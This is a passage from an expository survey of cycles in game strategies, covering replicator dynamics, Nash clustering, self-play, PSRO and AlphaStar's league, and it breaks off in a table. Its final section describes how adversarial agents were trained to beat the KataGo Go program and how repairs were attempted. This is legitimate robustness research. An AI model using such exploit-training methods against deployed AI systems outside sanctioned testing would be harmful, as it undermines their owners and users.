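*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy et al., 2025) uses the same representation to study how populations change. It shows that in a zero-sum game, the replicator equation turns into a set of linked oscillators, a bit like pendulums joined by springs. Strategies that have no place in the equilibrium die out. If more than one remains, their shares keep changing and repeatedly return to almost the same values. The number of oscillators depends on the number of discs, so even a population with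 thousands of strategies may have simple dynamics.

In a population that cycles among strategies, those with above-average payoffs spread at every moment, yet the population never improves overall. Averaged over a long time, the share of each strategy matches an equilibrium, but the shares on a given day may be far from it. Even the long-run match holds only if the population adjusts continuously. If it adjusts in discrete steps, it drifts away from the equilibrium.

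### Rock, paper, scissors under the replicator equation

Now let a win in rock, paper, scissors pay a, a loss cost b, and a tie pay nothing. With x_R, x_P and x_S as the shares of the three strategies, rock's expected payoff is

f_R = a·x_S − b·x_P

and the other two follow the same pattern. To see where the population goes, it helps to track the product of the shares, V = x_R·x_P·x_S. V is largest, at 1/27, when each strategy has a third of the population, and it is zero when any strategy is missing. The replicator equation gives

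d(ln V)/dt = (a − b) · ½[(x_R − x_P)² + (x_P − x_S)² + (x_S − x_R)²]

The expression in square brackets is positive unless all the shares are equal, so the sign of a − b decides the outcome.

If a is larger than b, V rises and the population spirals in towards equal shares. If a and b are equal, V stays constant and the population circles forever. For example, if a population starts with 50% rock and 25% each of paper and scissors, each strategy's share swings between 19% and 50%. If b is larger than a, V falls and the population spirals outward.

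Splitting the payoffs into two parts makes the reason clearer. One part is a zero-sum cycle with stakes of (a + b)/2. The other is a payment of (a − b)/2 to both players whenever they choose differently. The cycle keeps the population turning, and the shared payment pulls it inward or pushes it outward. Claussen and Traulsen (2008) describe the same effect from a player's point of view in *Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations*, where the best way to avoid large losses is to stay with the majority.

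Near the centre, one full turn takes about 22/(a + b) time units. If a is 1 and b is 1.2, a turn takes about ten time units, and the distance from the centre doubles every 21 time units. Turns take longer farther out. The population spends a long time with nearly everyone playing rock, then nearly everyone playing paper, then scissors, and each of these periods lasts about b/a times as long as the one before. The rare strategies also get rarer with each turn. With the same a and b, a strategy that falls to one in a thousand in one turn falls to roughly one in 150,000 in the next and one in 900 million in the one after.

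The rule that compares a with b is reliable only if payoffs alone matter. Kuperman (2026), in *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics*, added two biological effects: individuals must find a mate with the same strategy, and each strategy does worse as it becomes crowded. When mates are easy to find, crowding holds back whichever strategy is common, and equal shares can be stable even if b is larger than a. When mates are hard to find, equal shares can be unstable even if a is larger than b. The endless circles at a = b disappear in almost any such variation.

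### How a finite population loses strategies

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population, so a strategy used by one player in 900 million still exists and can recover. In a population of 10,000, a share that small means no player uses the strategy, so copying cannot bring it back.

Once one of the three strategies disappears, a second soon follows, leaving the strategy that the first one used to beat. If scissors dies out first, for example, paper beats rock and takes over permanently.

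Chance can cause this even when b is not larger than a. In a finite population, chance affects who copies whom, so the shares don't follow the equation exactly. Small random changes move the population between circles, on average outward. Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, simulated this process with three copying rules. When a and b were equal, the first extinction occurred after an average of 0.54N² steps in a population of N players, where each step gives one player a chance to copy another. This is 54 steps per player in a population of 100 and 5,400 in a population of 10,000. The strength of selection made no difference.

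If a is larger than b, selection pulls the population back towards the centre while chance pushes it out. Chance matters less in larger populations, so there is a critical size at which the two balance. For a win of 1 and a loss of s, Claussen and Traulsen calculated it for one copying rule as

N_c = 21 / (w(1 − s))

where w measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. With s = 0.8 and w = 0.45, the critical size is about 233 players. Above it, coexistence is likely, and Schütt and Claussen found that the average time to the first extinction then grows exponentially with the size of the population. The formula averages over all possible shares, so it gives no guarantee for a population that is already lopsided.

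Newcomers can reverse these losses. *Demographic noise slows down cycles of dominance* (2017) discusses a model in which players occasionally switch strategies at random. If they switch to each of the other two strategies at a rate above (b − a)/18, equal shares become stable even though losses exceed wins. For a = 1 and b = 1.2, this rate is about 1.1% per time unit. At lower rates, the population settles into a steady cycle instead of spiraling outward. A population that regularly receives different strategies is therefore much less likely to get stuck than a closed one.

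### Whether cycles prevent takeovers

A cycle can stop a strategy from taking over only if the cycle is strong enough to reverse the result of at least one pairing. In the example with A, B and C, the cycle has to be stronger than the gap between the highest and lowest ratings. If cycles occur mainly among strategies of similar skill, as the spinning-top hypothesis holds, a clearly superior strategy still takes over.

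The protection also depends on the counter-strategy being available when someone needs it. Even an intact cycle can look like a series of takeovers. When b is larger than a, nearly everyone uses the same strategy most of the time, so an observer who watches for less than one period will conclude that that strategy has won.

Where cycles persist, they preserve variety. The review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) also describes cycles that appear in games where players contribute to a shared good, once players can choose to stay out. Free riders do better than contributors, but when free riding is common, players do better by staying out, and when most players stay out, they do better by contributing again. Contributing therefore survives where free riders would otherwise have eliminated it.

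The drawback is that players may keep adapting without improving, as in naive self-play. This is harmless if adapting takes no resources. But suppose that players of rock, paper, scissors can give up 0.1 points to predict an opponent's move, and that two players who both do so tie. Against an ordinary player, a predictor earns 0.9 points and another ordinary player earns 0. Against a predictor, they earn −0.1 and −1. Predicting earns more in both cases, so everyone does it, and everyone ends up with 0.1 points less than if nobody had.

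As with the fee in the market example, the harm comes from the effort of keeping up. If that effort also produces something useful outside the contest, such as better forecasting methods, the players may still be better off overall. We therefore can't tell whether a cycle is good or bad without knowing something about how much effort it takes to participate.

### Why zero-sum games cannot show collective loss

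In a symmetric zero-sum game, the average payoff stays at zero whichever strategies spread. Games such as chess and Go can therefore show how a strategy spreads, but not whether its spread harms the population as a whole.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) provides a way to study cycles in general-sum games. It splits any game with a finite number of players and strategies into three parts. In the potential part, players behave as if they all wanted to maximize the same quantity. The harmonic part contains the conflicts that lead to cycles, and rock, paper, scissors with equal wins and losses is purely harmonic. The nonstrategic part is the payoff each player gets from other players' choices, regardless of their own.

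The nonstrategic part doesn't affect the equilibria, because it cancels just as the value of meeting a helper does in the donation game. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same principle, that two games have identical equilibria if their players have the same incentives to switch strategies.

In that game, where helping costs 0.1 and gives the other player 1, the harmonic part is zero and the other two parts are:

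| | Other player helps | Other player does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Potential part if you help | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Potential part if you do not help | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Nonstrategic part | +0.95 | −0.05 |

When the population goes from all helpers to all non-helpers, the potential part of each player's payoff rises by 0.1, and selection responds only to this gain. The nonstrategic part falls by 1, so each player's total payoff falls by 0.9.

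The same method explains why ratings in a zero-sum game cannot reveal such a loss. The difference between two ratings is the player's own rating, which belongs to the potential part, minus the opponent's rating, which is nonstrategic. In the example with A, B and C, if everyone switches from C to A, each player gains 0.2 from a better strategy and loses 0.2 from facing better opponents. These amounts always cancel in a zero-sum game but need not in a general-sum game.

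Candogan and colleagues also proved that the nonstrategic part of any game can be replaced so that the game's pure equilibria, in which nobody randomizes, are exactly its Pareto optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. For instance, if "help" in the donation game harmed the other player by 1, the incentives would be the same and refusing to help would still take over, but that would now leave everyone better off.

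## Payoff tables measured from real games

Whether cycles prevent takeovers depends partly on whether they include the best strategies or only mediocre ones. Researchers have looked for cycles in board games, video games, chess databases, tennis results and card tournaments.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind studied what the games people enjoy have in common. They suggest that in these games, people who practise start to beat people who don't, which requires a ranking. They also suggest that players of similar skill have different styles and that some styles counter others, which produces cycles.

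The hypothesis is that these cycles occur mostly among average players, who have many styles, each with weaknesses that some other style exploits. Fewer styles remain among the best players, and skill decides most of their games. The weakest strategies are those that try to lose, and there are few ways to lose to everybody. A drawing with skill on the vertical axis and the amount of cycling as the width therefore looks like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

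If this is right, strategies of average strength may replace one another in cycles for a long time, but a strategy near the top has few counters and can spread through the whole population.

### Why long cycles must exist

Czarnecki and colleagues proved that many games contain enormous cycles. Their proof gives each strategy an identity number, encoded in its opening moves. Each strategy identifies its opponent from those moves and follows a shared list of which strategy should win each pairing. The designated loser resigns or plays badly. The list can contain any set of wins and losses, so it can put all the strategies into one long cycle.

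The length of the cycle depends on how many identities the players can signal while both a win and a loss are still possible. A free choice between two moves signals one bit, and n bits are enough for 2ⁿ identities. Rock, paper, scissors allows no signalling because the first move decides the result. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, which is enough for 47 strategies.

In Go, Black can fill one half of the board and White the other, so that neither captures any stones. Each player has 180 points to fill and can signal about 1,000 bits through the order in which they fill them. Black can then win by playing on the one remaining empty point, or lose by resigning. Go therefore has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, a number with 302 digits. In video games such as StarCraft, players can signal 36,000 bits at 60 actions a second for ten minutes.

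Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that nobody plays like this. The proof works for any list of results, including one in which the same 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies form a perfect ladder, so it does not show that cycles are typical of Go.

It also does not establish that cycles become rarer near the top. For tic-tac-toe, Czarnecki and colleagues repeated the calculation for players who look a fixed number of moves ahead, and the guaranteed length of the cycle fell quickly as the players looked further. But the guaranteed length is only a minimum, so the actual cycles could stay long even as it falls.

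### Nash clustering

Czarnecki and colleagues introduced Nash clustering to locate the cycles in a payoff table. The method finds the equilibrium of the whole table and puts every strategy with a share in that equilibrium into the first cluster. It then removes those strategies and repeats the process on the rest, forming a new cluster each time, until no strategies are left. A cluster's position in this order measures skill, and its size measures cycling.

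Here is an invented example with five strategies, where +1 is a win for the strategy in the row:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| E | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A beats all the others, so at the equilibrium everyone uses A, and A is the first cluster. Without A, the equilibrium gives a third each to B, C and D, which beat one another in a circle. E gets no share because it averages −1/3 against this mixture. B, C and D are therefore the second cluster, and E is the third. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, so the shape is narrow at both ends and wider in the middle, like a small spinning top.

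Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a higher cluster does at least as well as a lower one when both mix their strategies as well as they can. A strategy in the lower cluster can still beat one in the higher cluster, as E beats D. Grouping strategies into clusters can therefore hide a cycle. For example, D beats B, B beats E and E beats D, but E is in a cluster of its own. Researchers therefore also count the cycles of three that pass through each strategy.

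A large cluster may also contain no cycle. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so any mixture of perfect players is an equilibrium. When there are several equilibria, the method picks the most evenly spread one, which includes every perfect player in the table. Czarnecki and colleagues note that this choice may make the top look wider than necessary.

The clusters depend on which strategies are in the table. If D were missing from the example, the other four could be ranked so that each beats every strategy below it.

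### Nine games and a thousand agents

Even tic-tac-toe has about 10⁵⁶⁷ different strategies, so nobody can fill in its whole payoff table. Instead, Czarnecki and colleagues built 2,000 agents for each of eight board games, using two standard methods of searching through possible moves. Varying how far the agents searched produced different levels of skill, and changing the random numbers produced different behaviour at the same level. In each game, 900 of the agents tried to lose. Each pair played twice, swapping sides. After the researchers removed agents with identical results, about 1,000 were left in a typical game.

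The boards were small, with Go played on 3×3 and 4×4 boards instead of the usual 19×19. The other board games were Hex, two sizes of Quoridor, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses. The ninth table covered 900 StarCraft II agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for that game.

All nine tables had their largest clusters at medium skill. The researchers also invented a toy game in which players take turns flipping a bit, leaving it alone or ending the game by naming its value. They listed all 161 of its strategies, so the table needed no sampling, and it had the same shape. The proof guarantees that any pattern of results can occur among only four of the game's strategies, but the largest cluster had 40.

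Several games that theorists invented did not fit. The disc game is cyclic throughout. In Blotto, two players divide the same number of soldiers among several fields, and whoever sends more soldiers to a field wins it. With five soldiers each and three fields, 3-2-0 loses to 0-3-2, which loses to 2-0-3, which loses to 3-2-0. Better play doesn't remove such cycles, because any fixed division has a counter, so the best players must choose at random among many. The clusters in Blotto therefore keep growing with skill. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, gave similar results.

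### The population-size test

Czarnecki and colleagues then tested how cycles affect learning. Their procedure keeps a fixed number of strategies, starting with the weakest in the table. At each step, it replaces the oldest one with the weakest strategy that beats the current set on average.

This procedure never finds A in the example above if it has room for only one strategy. Starting from D, it moves to E, the weakest strategy that beats D, then to B or C, and eventually back to D. With room for two, it starts with D and E. B no longer qualifies because it beats E but loses to D, so the procedure adds C and reaches A within two more steps.

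The measured games mostly behaved the same way. Small sets of strategies cycled, and somewhat larger ones improved before getting stuck in a better cycle. Above a critical size, which differed between games, the procedure reached the best strategies in almost every case. In the disc game it cycled at every size, and in a game with a perfect ranking a single strategy was enough. Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that if the set contains an entire cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the set must come from a higher cluster.

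Taking the weakest candidate makes the test hard, because a procedure that took the strongest would find A in the first step. Czarnecki and colleagues chose this rule to offset their samples' bias towards strong agents and to imitate ordinary training more closely. Users who copy the most successful agent they can find may need much less variety to escape a cycle.

Variety helped one strategy take over in this test, whereas in rock, paper, scissors it prevents any strategy from doing so. Strategies that had to beat many different opponents could advance only by being better overall. An agent ecosystem with many kinds of agents could therefore move towards a single winner faster than one with few, if its game has a narrow top.

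### How the sample shapes the top

The spinning top could partly come from the choice of agents. Czarnecki and colleagues also generated random games by drawing each strategy's skill from a bell curve and adding noise to each pairing. The payoff tables of these games have the same spinning-top shape, even though the games have no rules or styles of play.

Cycles form where the noise outweighs the gaps in skill, and most strategies with nearly equal skill are close to the average. A narrow band around the average contains about seven times as many strategies as an equally narrow band two standard deviations higher, and about 400 times as many groups of three that could form a cycle. A sample with many average agents therefore tends to look like a spinning top. In these experiments, the researchers' settings determined how many strong and average strategies there were, though strong ones may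 really be rarer. A fairer test would compare, across skill levels, the share of groups of three that form cycles.

The narrow bottom has a similar problem in the board games, where nearly half the original agents tried to lose. The AlphaStar agents never tried to lose, but their table also had a narrow bottom. Czarnecki and colleagues attribute this to later agents having trained to beat the earliest ones, which never learned to defend themselves. The researchers say this table describes AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself.

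Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, show how much the choice of agents matters. They analysed payoff tables as networks, with arrows leading from each strategy to those that do better against it. Seven versions of the Go program AlphaGo formed a ranking with no cycles, while a sample of search-based agents on a 3×3 board was strongly cyclic. The two groups played on different boards, but they also had different purposes. DeepMind had built the AlphaGo versions to win, whereas the sample was meant to cover many ways of playing. They call the choice of a representative sample an important open problem.

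They also mapped games by the structure of their networks. Hex, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four were close together, but the AlphaStar table was in a separate group with the random games and a noisy ranking. Tables that look like spinning tops can therefore differ a lot in other ways.

For a population of AI agents, the relevant sample is the agents that people would use. Few owners would deploy an agent that tries to lose or plays at random, so a table full of such agents may overstate the cycles among agents in use. A table of successive versions from one developer may understate them, because it leaves out rivals built to exploit those versions' weaknesses.

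### Chess players and their ratings

Records of human games avoid the problem of artificial agents. For *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) collected more than a billion games from two chess websites and sampled 120,000 games a month from the larger one, Lichess. In every year from 2013 to 2020, they found the largest clusters and the most cycles at ratings between 1300 and 1700. In their version of the population-size test, sets of 50 or more strategies reached the top.

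These results are weaker evidence than they appear from the amount of data, because a "strategy" in this study is a narrow band of ratings. Each band combines the games of many people with different styles, so a cycle among styles would mostly average out. A cycle among neighbouring bands could easily be noise. When two bands are 10 points apart, the higher one's expected score under Elo is 51.4%, and it takes roughly 5,000 games to distinguish this from an even match. With much less data, the winner of each pairing is close to random, and random results among three bands form a cycle a quarter of the time.

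When two rating bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo predicts. These predicted results cannot form cycles among themselves. The gaps are likely to be most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so filling them in this way could by itself make the ends look narrower than the middle.

Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that players get stuck at ratings between 1300 and 1700 because there are many counter-strategies at that level. But most players are also in this range, so the pattern might only reflect the larger amount of data there.

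Ratings are also a difficult measure of skill to use because they can depend on who plays whom. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that this happens whenever a game doesn't fit Elo's assumptions exactly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If A and C never meet, Elo ranks A first and C last, and predicts that A beats C 90% of the time. If instead A and B never meet, Elo ranks B first and A last. Chess websites usually pair players with similar ratings, so the ratings in such a study partly depend on the pairing system.

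Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players instead of bands, using 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players and 1.7 million StarCraft II games from tournaments. They fitted a single disc to the chess and StarCraft II results separately. This is the two-number model from the previous section, which must be either transitive or cyclic as a whole. For chess players who had met more than 80 times, the disc was fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among players who had met more than 200 times. These results agree with the idea that chess has a narrow top, but a single disc captures only the main pattern and would miss smaller cycles.

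### Cycles or upsets

Other studies have counted cycles directly. *JiangJun* (2023) also found cycles in human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using clustering and counts of three-cycles. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) compared language models in board-game contests and found many cycles in every game except chess.

*Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) counted groups of three professional players in which each leads one of the others head to head. Such cycles made up 12.4% of the groups in men's tennis and 13.9% in women's. Both rates are about halfway between a strict ranking, which would produce no cycles, and coin tosses, which would produce 25%.

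Even so, these cycles may only be upsets. If tennis had a perfect ranking and the better player led each head-to-head record with probability p, three players would appear to form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). The men's figure fits a p of about 86% and the women's a p of about 83%, so the counts alone are not evidence that playing styles counter each other. Tang and colleagues add that with data this sparse, even a weak form of transitivity is hard to reject.

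### A cycle among card decks

The clearest measured cycle comes from a game with fewer strategies and more data on each. In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, Ramos and Soria (2026) collected results for 14 popular decks at Pokémon card tournaments in January and February 2026. Players choose a deck before they know their opponent's. Counting a tie as half a win, Dragapult beats Charizard about 66% of the time, Charizard beats Gardevoir 58%, and Gardevoir beats Dragapult 64%. When the table for these three decks is split into ratings and cycles, the cyclic part makes up 94%.

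Seven of the 14 decks have a share in the equilibrium, so Nash clustering puts half the table in the top cluster. The cluster's exact membership is uncertain. When Ramos and Soria counted ties as a third of a win, the equilibrium contained only six decks. When they varied the win rates within the margins of error 10,000 times, they got the same six in only 2.1% of the runs. But three decks, Raging Bolt, Mega Absol and Grimmsnarl, each appeared in more than 96% of the runs, so the top cluster is unlikely to consist of a single deck. The many worse decks outside the table may form even wider clusters, so the clusters could still narrow towards the top.

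Ramos and Soria also used the replicator equation to predict which decks would gain popularity, and compared three predictions with the trend one day after their data ended. Mega Absol and Gardevoir were rising, as predicted. Grimmsnarl was falling, although it had the highest average win rate of all 14 decks. Ramos and Soria attribute this to the rise of Mega Absol, which beats Grimmsnarl 62% of the time. The equation gives only the direction of change at the current shares, and those shares had started to change. A cycle would stop a strategy with a high average win rate from taking over in this way, but three decks over one day are very little evidence.

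Dragapult was the most common deck, with 15.5% of the field, even though it would win only 46.7% of its games against the 14 decks at their current shares. Ramos and Soria suggest that players may choose it out of habit or because they own the cards, and that a tournament format that rewards consistency may explain some of the choices. A model in which everyone copies the most successful strategy would leave out these influences.

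### Open and hidden choices

Czarnecki and colleagues contrast games that people enjoy with games that theorists invented, but their examples also differ in what players know when they move. In all eight board games, players take turns and can see everything. By a classic theorem, such a game has a perfect strategy, which never loses a pair of games in which the players swap sides. No cycle can include that strategy, so at the highest level of play these games can have draws but no cycles. The theorem does not apply to Blotto, Kuhn poker and rock, paper, scissors, because players hide something or choose at the same time.

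The Pokémon and StarCraft II results suggest that a narrow top depends more on open information than on whether people enjoy the game, though these are only two games. Many people enjoy Pokémon, but they choose their decks without seeing the opponent's, and several decks share the top. StarCraft II, where players also hide much of what they do, looked less transitive than chess.

Evidence from chess and Go gives little reason to expect that the best strategies for setting prices, bidding in auctions or negotiating will have no counters. Companies usually hide their plans in these activities, which, unlike chess and Go, were not selected for being fun. For example, dividing an advertising budget among several markets is more like Blotto than Go.

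Most of these games are also zero-sum, so their cycles cannot lower the population's total payoff. An exception in the survey by Omidshafiei and colleagues is the 11–20 game. Two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, where the best reply is 20 again.

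At equilibrium, players mix their requests and get 20 on average. But if everybody switches to the best reply at the same time, they always request the same amount and nobody gets the bonus. Their payoff falls step by step from 20 to 11, jumps back to 20, and averages 15.5 over the cycle, 4.5 less than at equilibrium. The loss would be smaller if players switched gradually, because some of them would then collect the bonus.

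## Training experiments with populations of game-playing AI

How developers train their agents affects which strategies a payoff table contains. Game-playing agents learn mostly by playing other agents. If all those opponents share a weakness, or all belong to one part of a cycle, a new agent may never learn to play against other kinds of opponents.

### Why self-play climbs or circles

In self-play, each improved version of an agent becomes its next opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this relies on the assumption that a version that beats the one before it also beats all the earlier ones.

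The assumption holds in a game where ratings decide every result. The agent can do better against any opponent only by raising the same rating, so in principle it could train against anyone. A copy of itself is the most useful opponent because the match is even. Under Elo's formula, a small rise in rating changes the probability p of winning in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in an even match but only about 0.01 against an opponent that the agent already beats 99% of the time. The same improvement therefore changes the results about 25 times as much in an even match, so even matches are much easier to learn from. Self-play keeps the matches even as the agent improves, so its rating keeps rising.

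In rock, paper, scissors, an agent that plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version always beats the previous one. A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor would see constant progress, even though the agent returns to rock after three rounds of training. In the disc game, the agent circles the origin in the same way.

### Policy-space response oracles

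One way to avoid this is to keep the old agents and train each new one against a mixture of them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call their version policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. A "policy" is a strategy, and an "oracle" is whatever training procedure finds a good reply to given opponents. The method has five steps:

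1. Start with one agent, such as one that moves at random.
2. Let all the agents in the collection play each other, and enter the results in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to give each agent a weight.
4. Train a new agent against opponents drawn at random according to these weights.
5. Add the new agent to the collection and go back to step 2. Stop when training no longer finds an agent that beats the mixture.

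Several older methods differ from each other only in how they set the weights:

| Weights | Method |
|---|---|
| Everything on the latest agent | Iterated best response, which resembles self-play |
| Equal weight on every earlier agent | Fictitious play |
| The equilibrium of the current table | Double oracle |

If the collection starts with rock, the best reply is paper. With only rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is to play paper, so the double oracle method trains against paper and finds scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium gives each a third of the weight. Nothing beats this mixture, so the method stops, whereas self-play would have gone on to rock again.

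Fictitious play takes longer to add scissors because it gives equal weight to every strategy added so far. Against a mixture of half rock and half paper, paper earns an average of 0.5 and scissors earns 0, so the method adds paper a second time before scissors becomes worth trying. Lanctot and colleagues mention such repeated replies as a drawback of equal weights.

In a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, the double oracle method always reaches an equilibrium if it finds a best reply each time. In the worst case, as in rock, paper, scissors, it has to list every strategy first. That would be impractical in a game like Go, although Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that the equilibria of many games need relatively few strategies. In practice, the replies come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from its rewards. These replies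 are only approximately best, so training may miss a winning reply.

Equilibrium weights can also be zero, and an agent with zero weight never appears in training, so the new agent may do badly against it. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every agent a minimum weight. One of their rules sets the weights using the replicator equation with a minimum for each share, so even a strategy that is doing badly stays in training. Strategies that spread through a population by copying have no guaranteed minimum share, so they can disappear.

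They also warn that agents that learn alongside each other, treating the others as part of their surroundings, can become so used to their training partners' habits that they do badly with anyone else. The problem gets worse when agents see less of what is around them.

### A version that rewards diversity

PSRO with equilibrium weights can stop before finding much better strategies. Suppose a collection contains weak forms of rock, paper and scissors, each beating its target only 60% of the time. No strategy beats an equal mixture of the three, so training ends. But there may be a form of paper that beats rock 90% of the time, which would be far more useful against someone who always plays rock.

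Balduzzi and colleagues designed a version called the rectified Nash response to find such strategies. At each step, every agent with a share in the equilibrium trains only against the agents it beats or ties with, in proportion to their shares. For example, an agent that plays paper trains against rock and gets better at beating it. If it trained against scissors instead, it would become more like rock, and the three strategies would grow more alike.

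The method aims to increase a measure of diversity,

d = Σ pᵢpⱼ · max(aᵢⱼ, 0)

where pᵢ is agent i's share in the equilibrium and aᵢⱼ is its advantage over agent j, measured as the probability of winning minus one half. For the weak forms of rock, paper and scissors, d is 0.033. If each beat its target 90% of the time, d would be 0.133. When one agent dominates all the others, d is zero.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared the methods on Blotto, with ten coins and three areas, and on Lotto, a similar but continuous game. With the same amount of training, the rectified version produced the strongest collection of agents in both games, and self-play produced the weakest. However, they had counted only the final agent from self-play. When they kept all of its agents, the self-play collection in Blotto slightly outperformed those trained with equilibrium weights or equal weights, but in Lotto it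 still came last. Much of self-play's weakness in Blotto therefore came from discarding old agents.

Ignoring weaknesses can also backfire. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) discusses a game that adds a fourth strategy, X, to rock, paper, scissors. X beats each of the other three, earning 0.4 each time. The rectified version trains rock only against rock and scissors. Rock already averages 0.5 against these two, and X would average only 0.4, so rock stays as it is. The same happens with paper and scissors, so the method never finds X. Training with ordinary equilibrium weights does find X, because X earns 0.4 against the equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors, while those three each average zero against it.

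Perez Nieves and colleagues instead give a new agent a bonus if its results against opponents differ from those of the existing agents. In a test on the table of 888 AlphaStar agents, their method came close to an unbeatable mixture with fewer than 50 strategies, while the other methods stopped improving earlier. The test only searched a finished table, though, and did not train new StarCraft players.

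### The AlphaStar league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained AlphaStar in a whole league of agents, most of which existed only to make a few others stronger. All of them started from an agent that had learned from records of human games. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes who played whom:

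| Agents | Opponents in training |
|---|---|
| Main agents | Themselves and all past players |
| Main exploiters | The main agents |
| League exploiters | All past players |

The "past players" are frozen copies that agents of all three kinds periodically add to the league. Main agents have to keep beating these copies, which makes it harder for them to forget how to handle an old strategy. A main exploiter, by contrast, can lose to everyone else in the league and still be useful if it finds a strategy the main agents cannot handle. After adding a copy to the league, an exploiter can go back to the agent trained on human games and look for another weakness from there.

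In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We Spoke to Google About Their AI That Can Play at StarCraft*, the professional player Dario Wünsch describes a match in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a gap in its defensive wall. Vinyals attributes this behaviour to reinforcement learning and especially to the exploiters.

AlphaStar's final agents reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server, according to Google DeepMind (2019). Perez Nieves and colleagues report that overcoming weaknesses mattered more in AlphaStar's training than amplifying strengths, whereas the rectified version prioritizes amplifying strengths.

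The exploiters missed some weaknesses. Grandmaster players still beat AlphaStar easily with a few uncommon strategies, such as building armed towers beside its base at the start of the game. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes a later system that gives each exploiter a specific goal. These exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. Many opponents can therefore still miss weaknesses if they all try similar things.

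### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go seems much better suited to self-play. Both players see the whole board, the best programs are far stronger than any human, and the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles at that level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training agents solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned from self-play. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and more search makes it stronger.

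The attacking agent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. Training began with early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones whenever the attacker won often enough.

The first successful attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Once KataGo followed a simple rule against passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

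Wang and colleagues then attacked the repaired program. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It also won 97% of games against the unrepaired KataGo when it examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. Even when examining ten million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

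The attacker loses to amateurs, amateurs lose to KataGo, and KataGo loses to the attacker, so the three form a cycle. In a population of only these three, each would make up about a third of the players at equilibrium, even though KataGo is far better at Go than the other two.

This cycle is hard to reconcile with the idea that strategies near the top have few counters, but it does not refute the whole hypothesis, which mostly concerns players of similar skill. The cycle links a very strong player to two weak ones. A perfect Go player would still have no counter, and a program as strong as KataGo without this weakness would take over the population in the example. The attacks reveal a gap in what KataGo had learned, which a table of results between agents built to play well would be unlikely to show.

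Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited this gap before they did. After they found the attack, one of them, an expert player, learned it by studying the games. That player won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people used similar attacks against several other leading programs. The counter-strategy was easy to copy once someone had found it, but until then KataGo would have looked unbeatable.

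### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attack won none of 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the new version. The retrained attacker won 47% of games, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair over a longer period, along with two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old type was the cause. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

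| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
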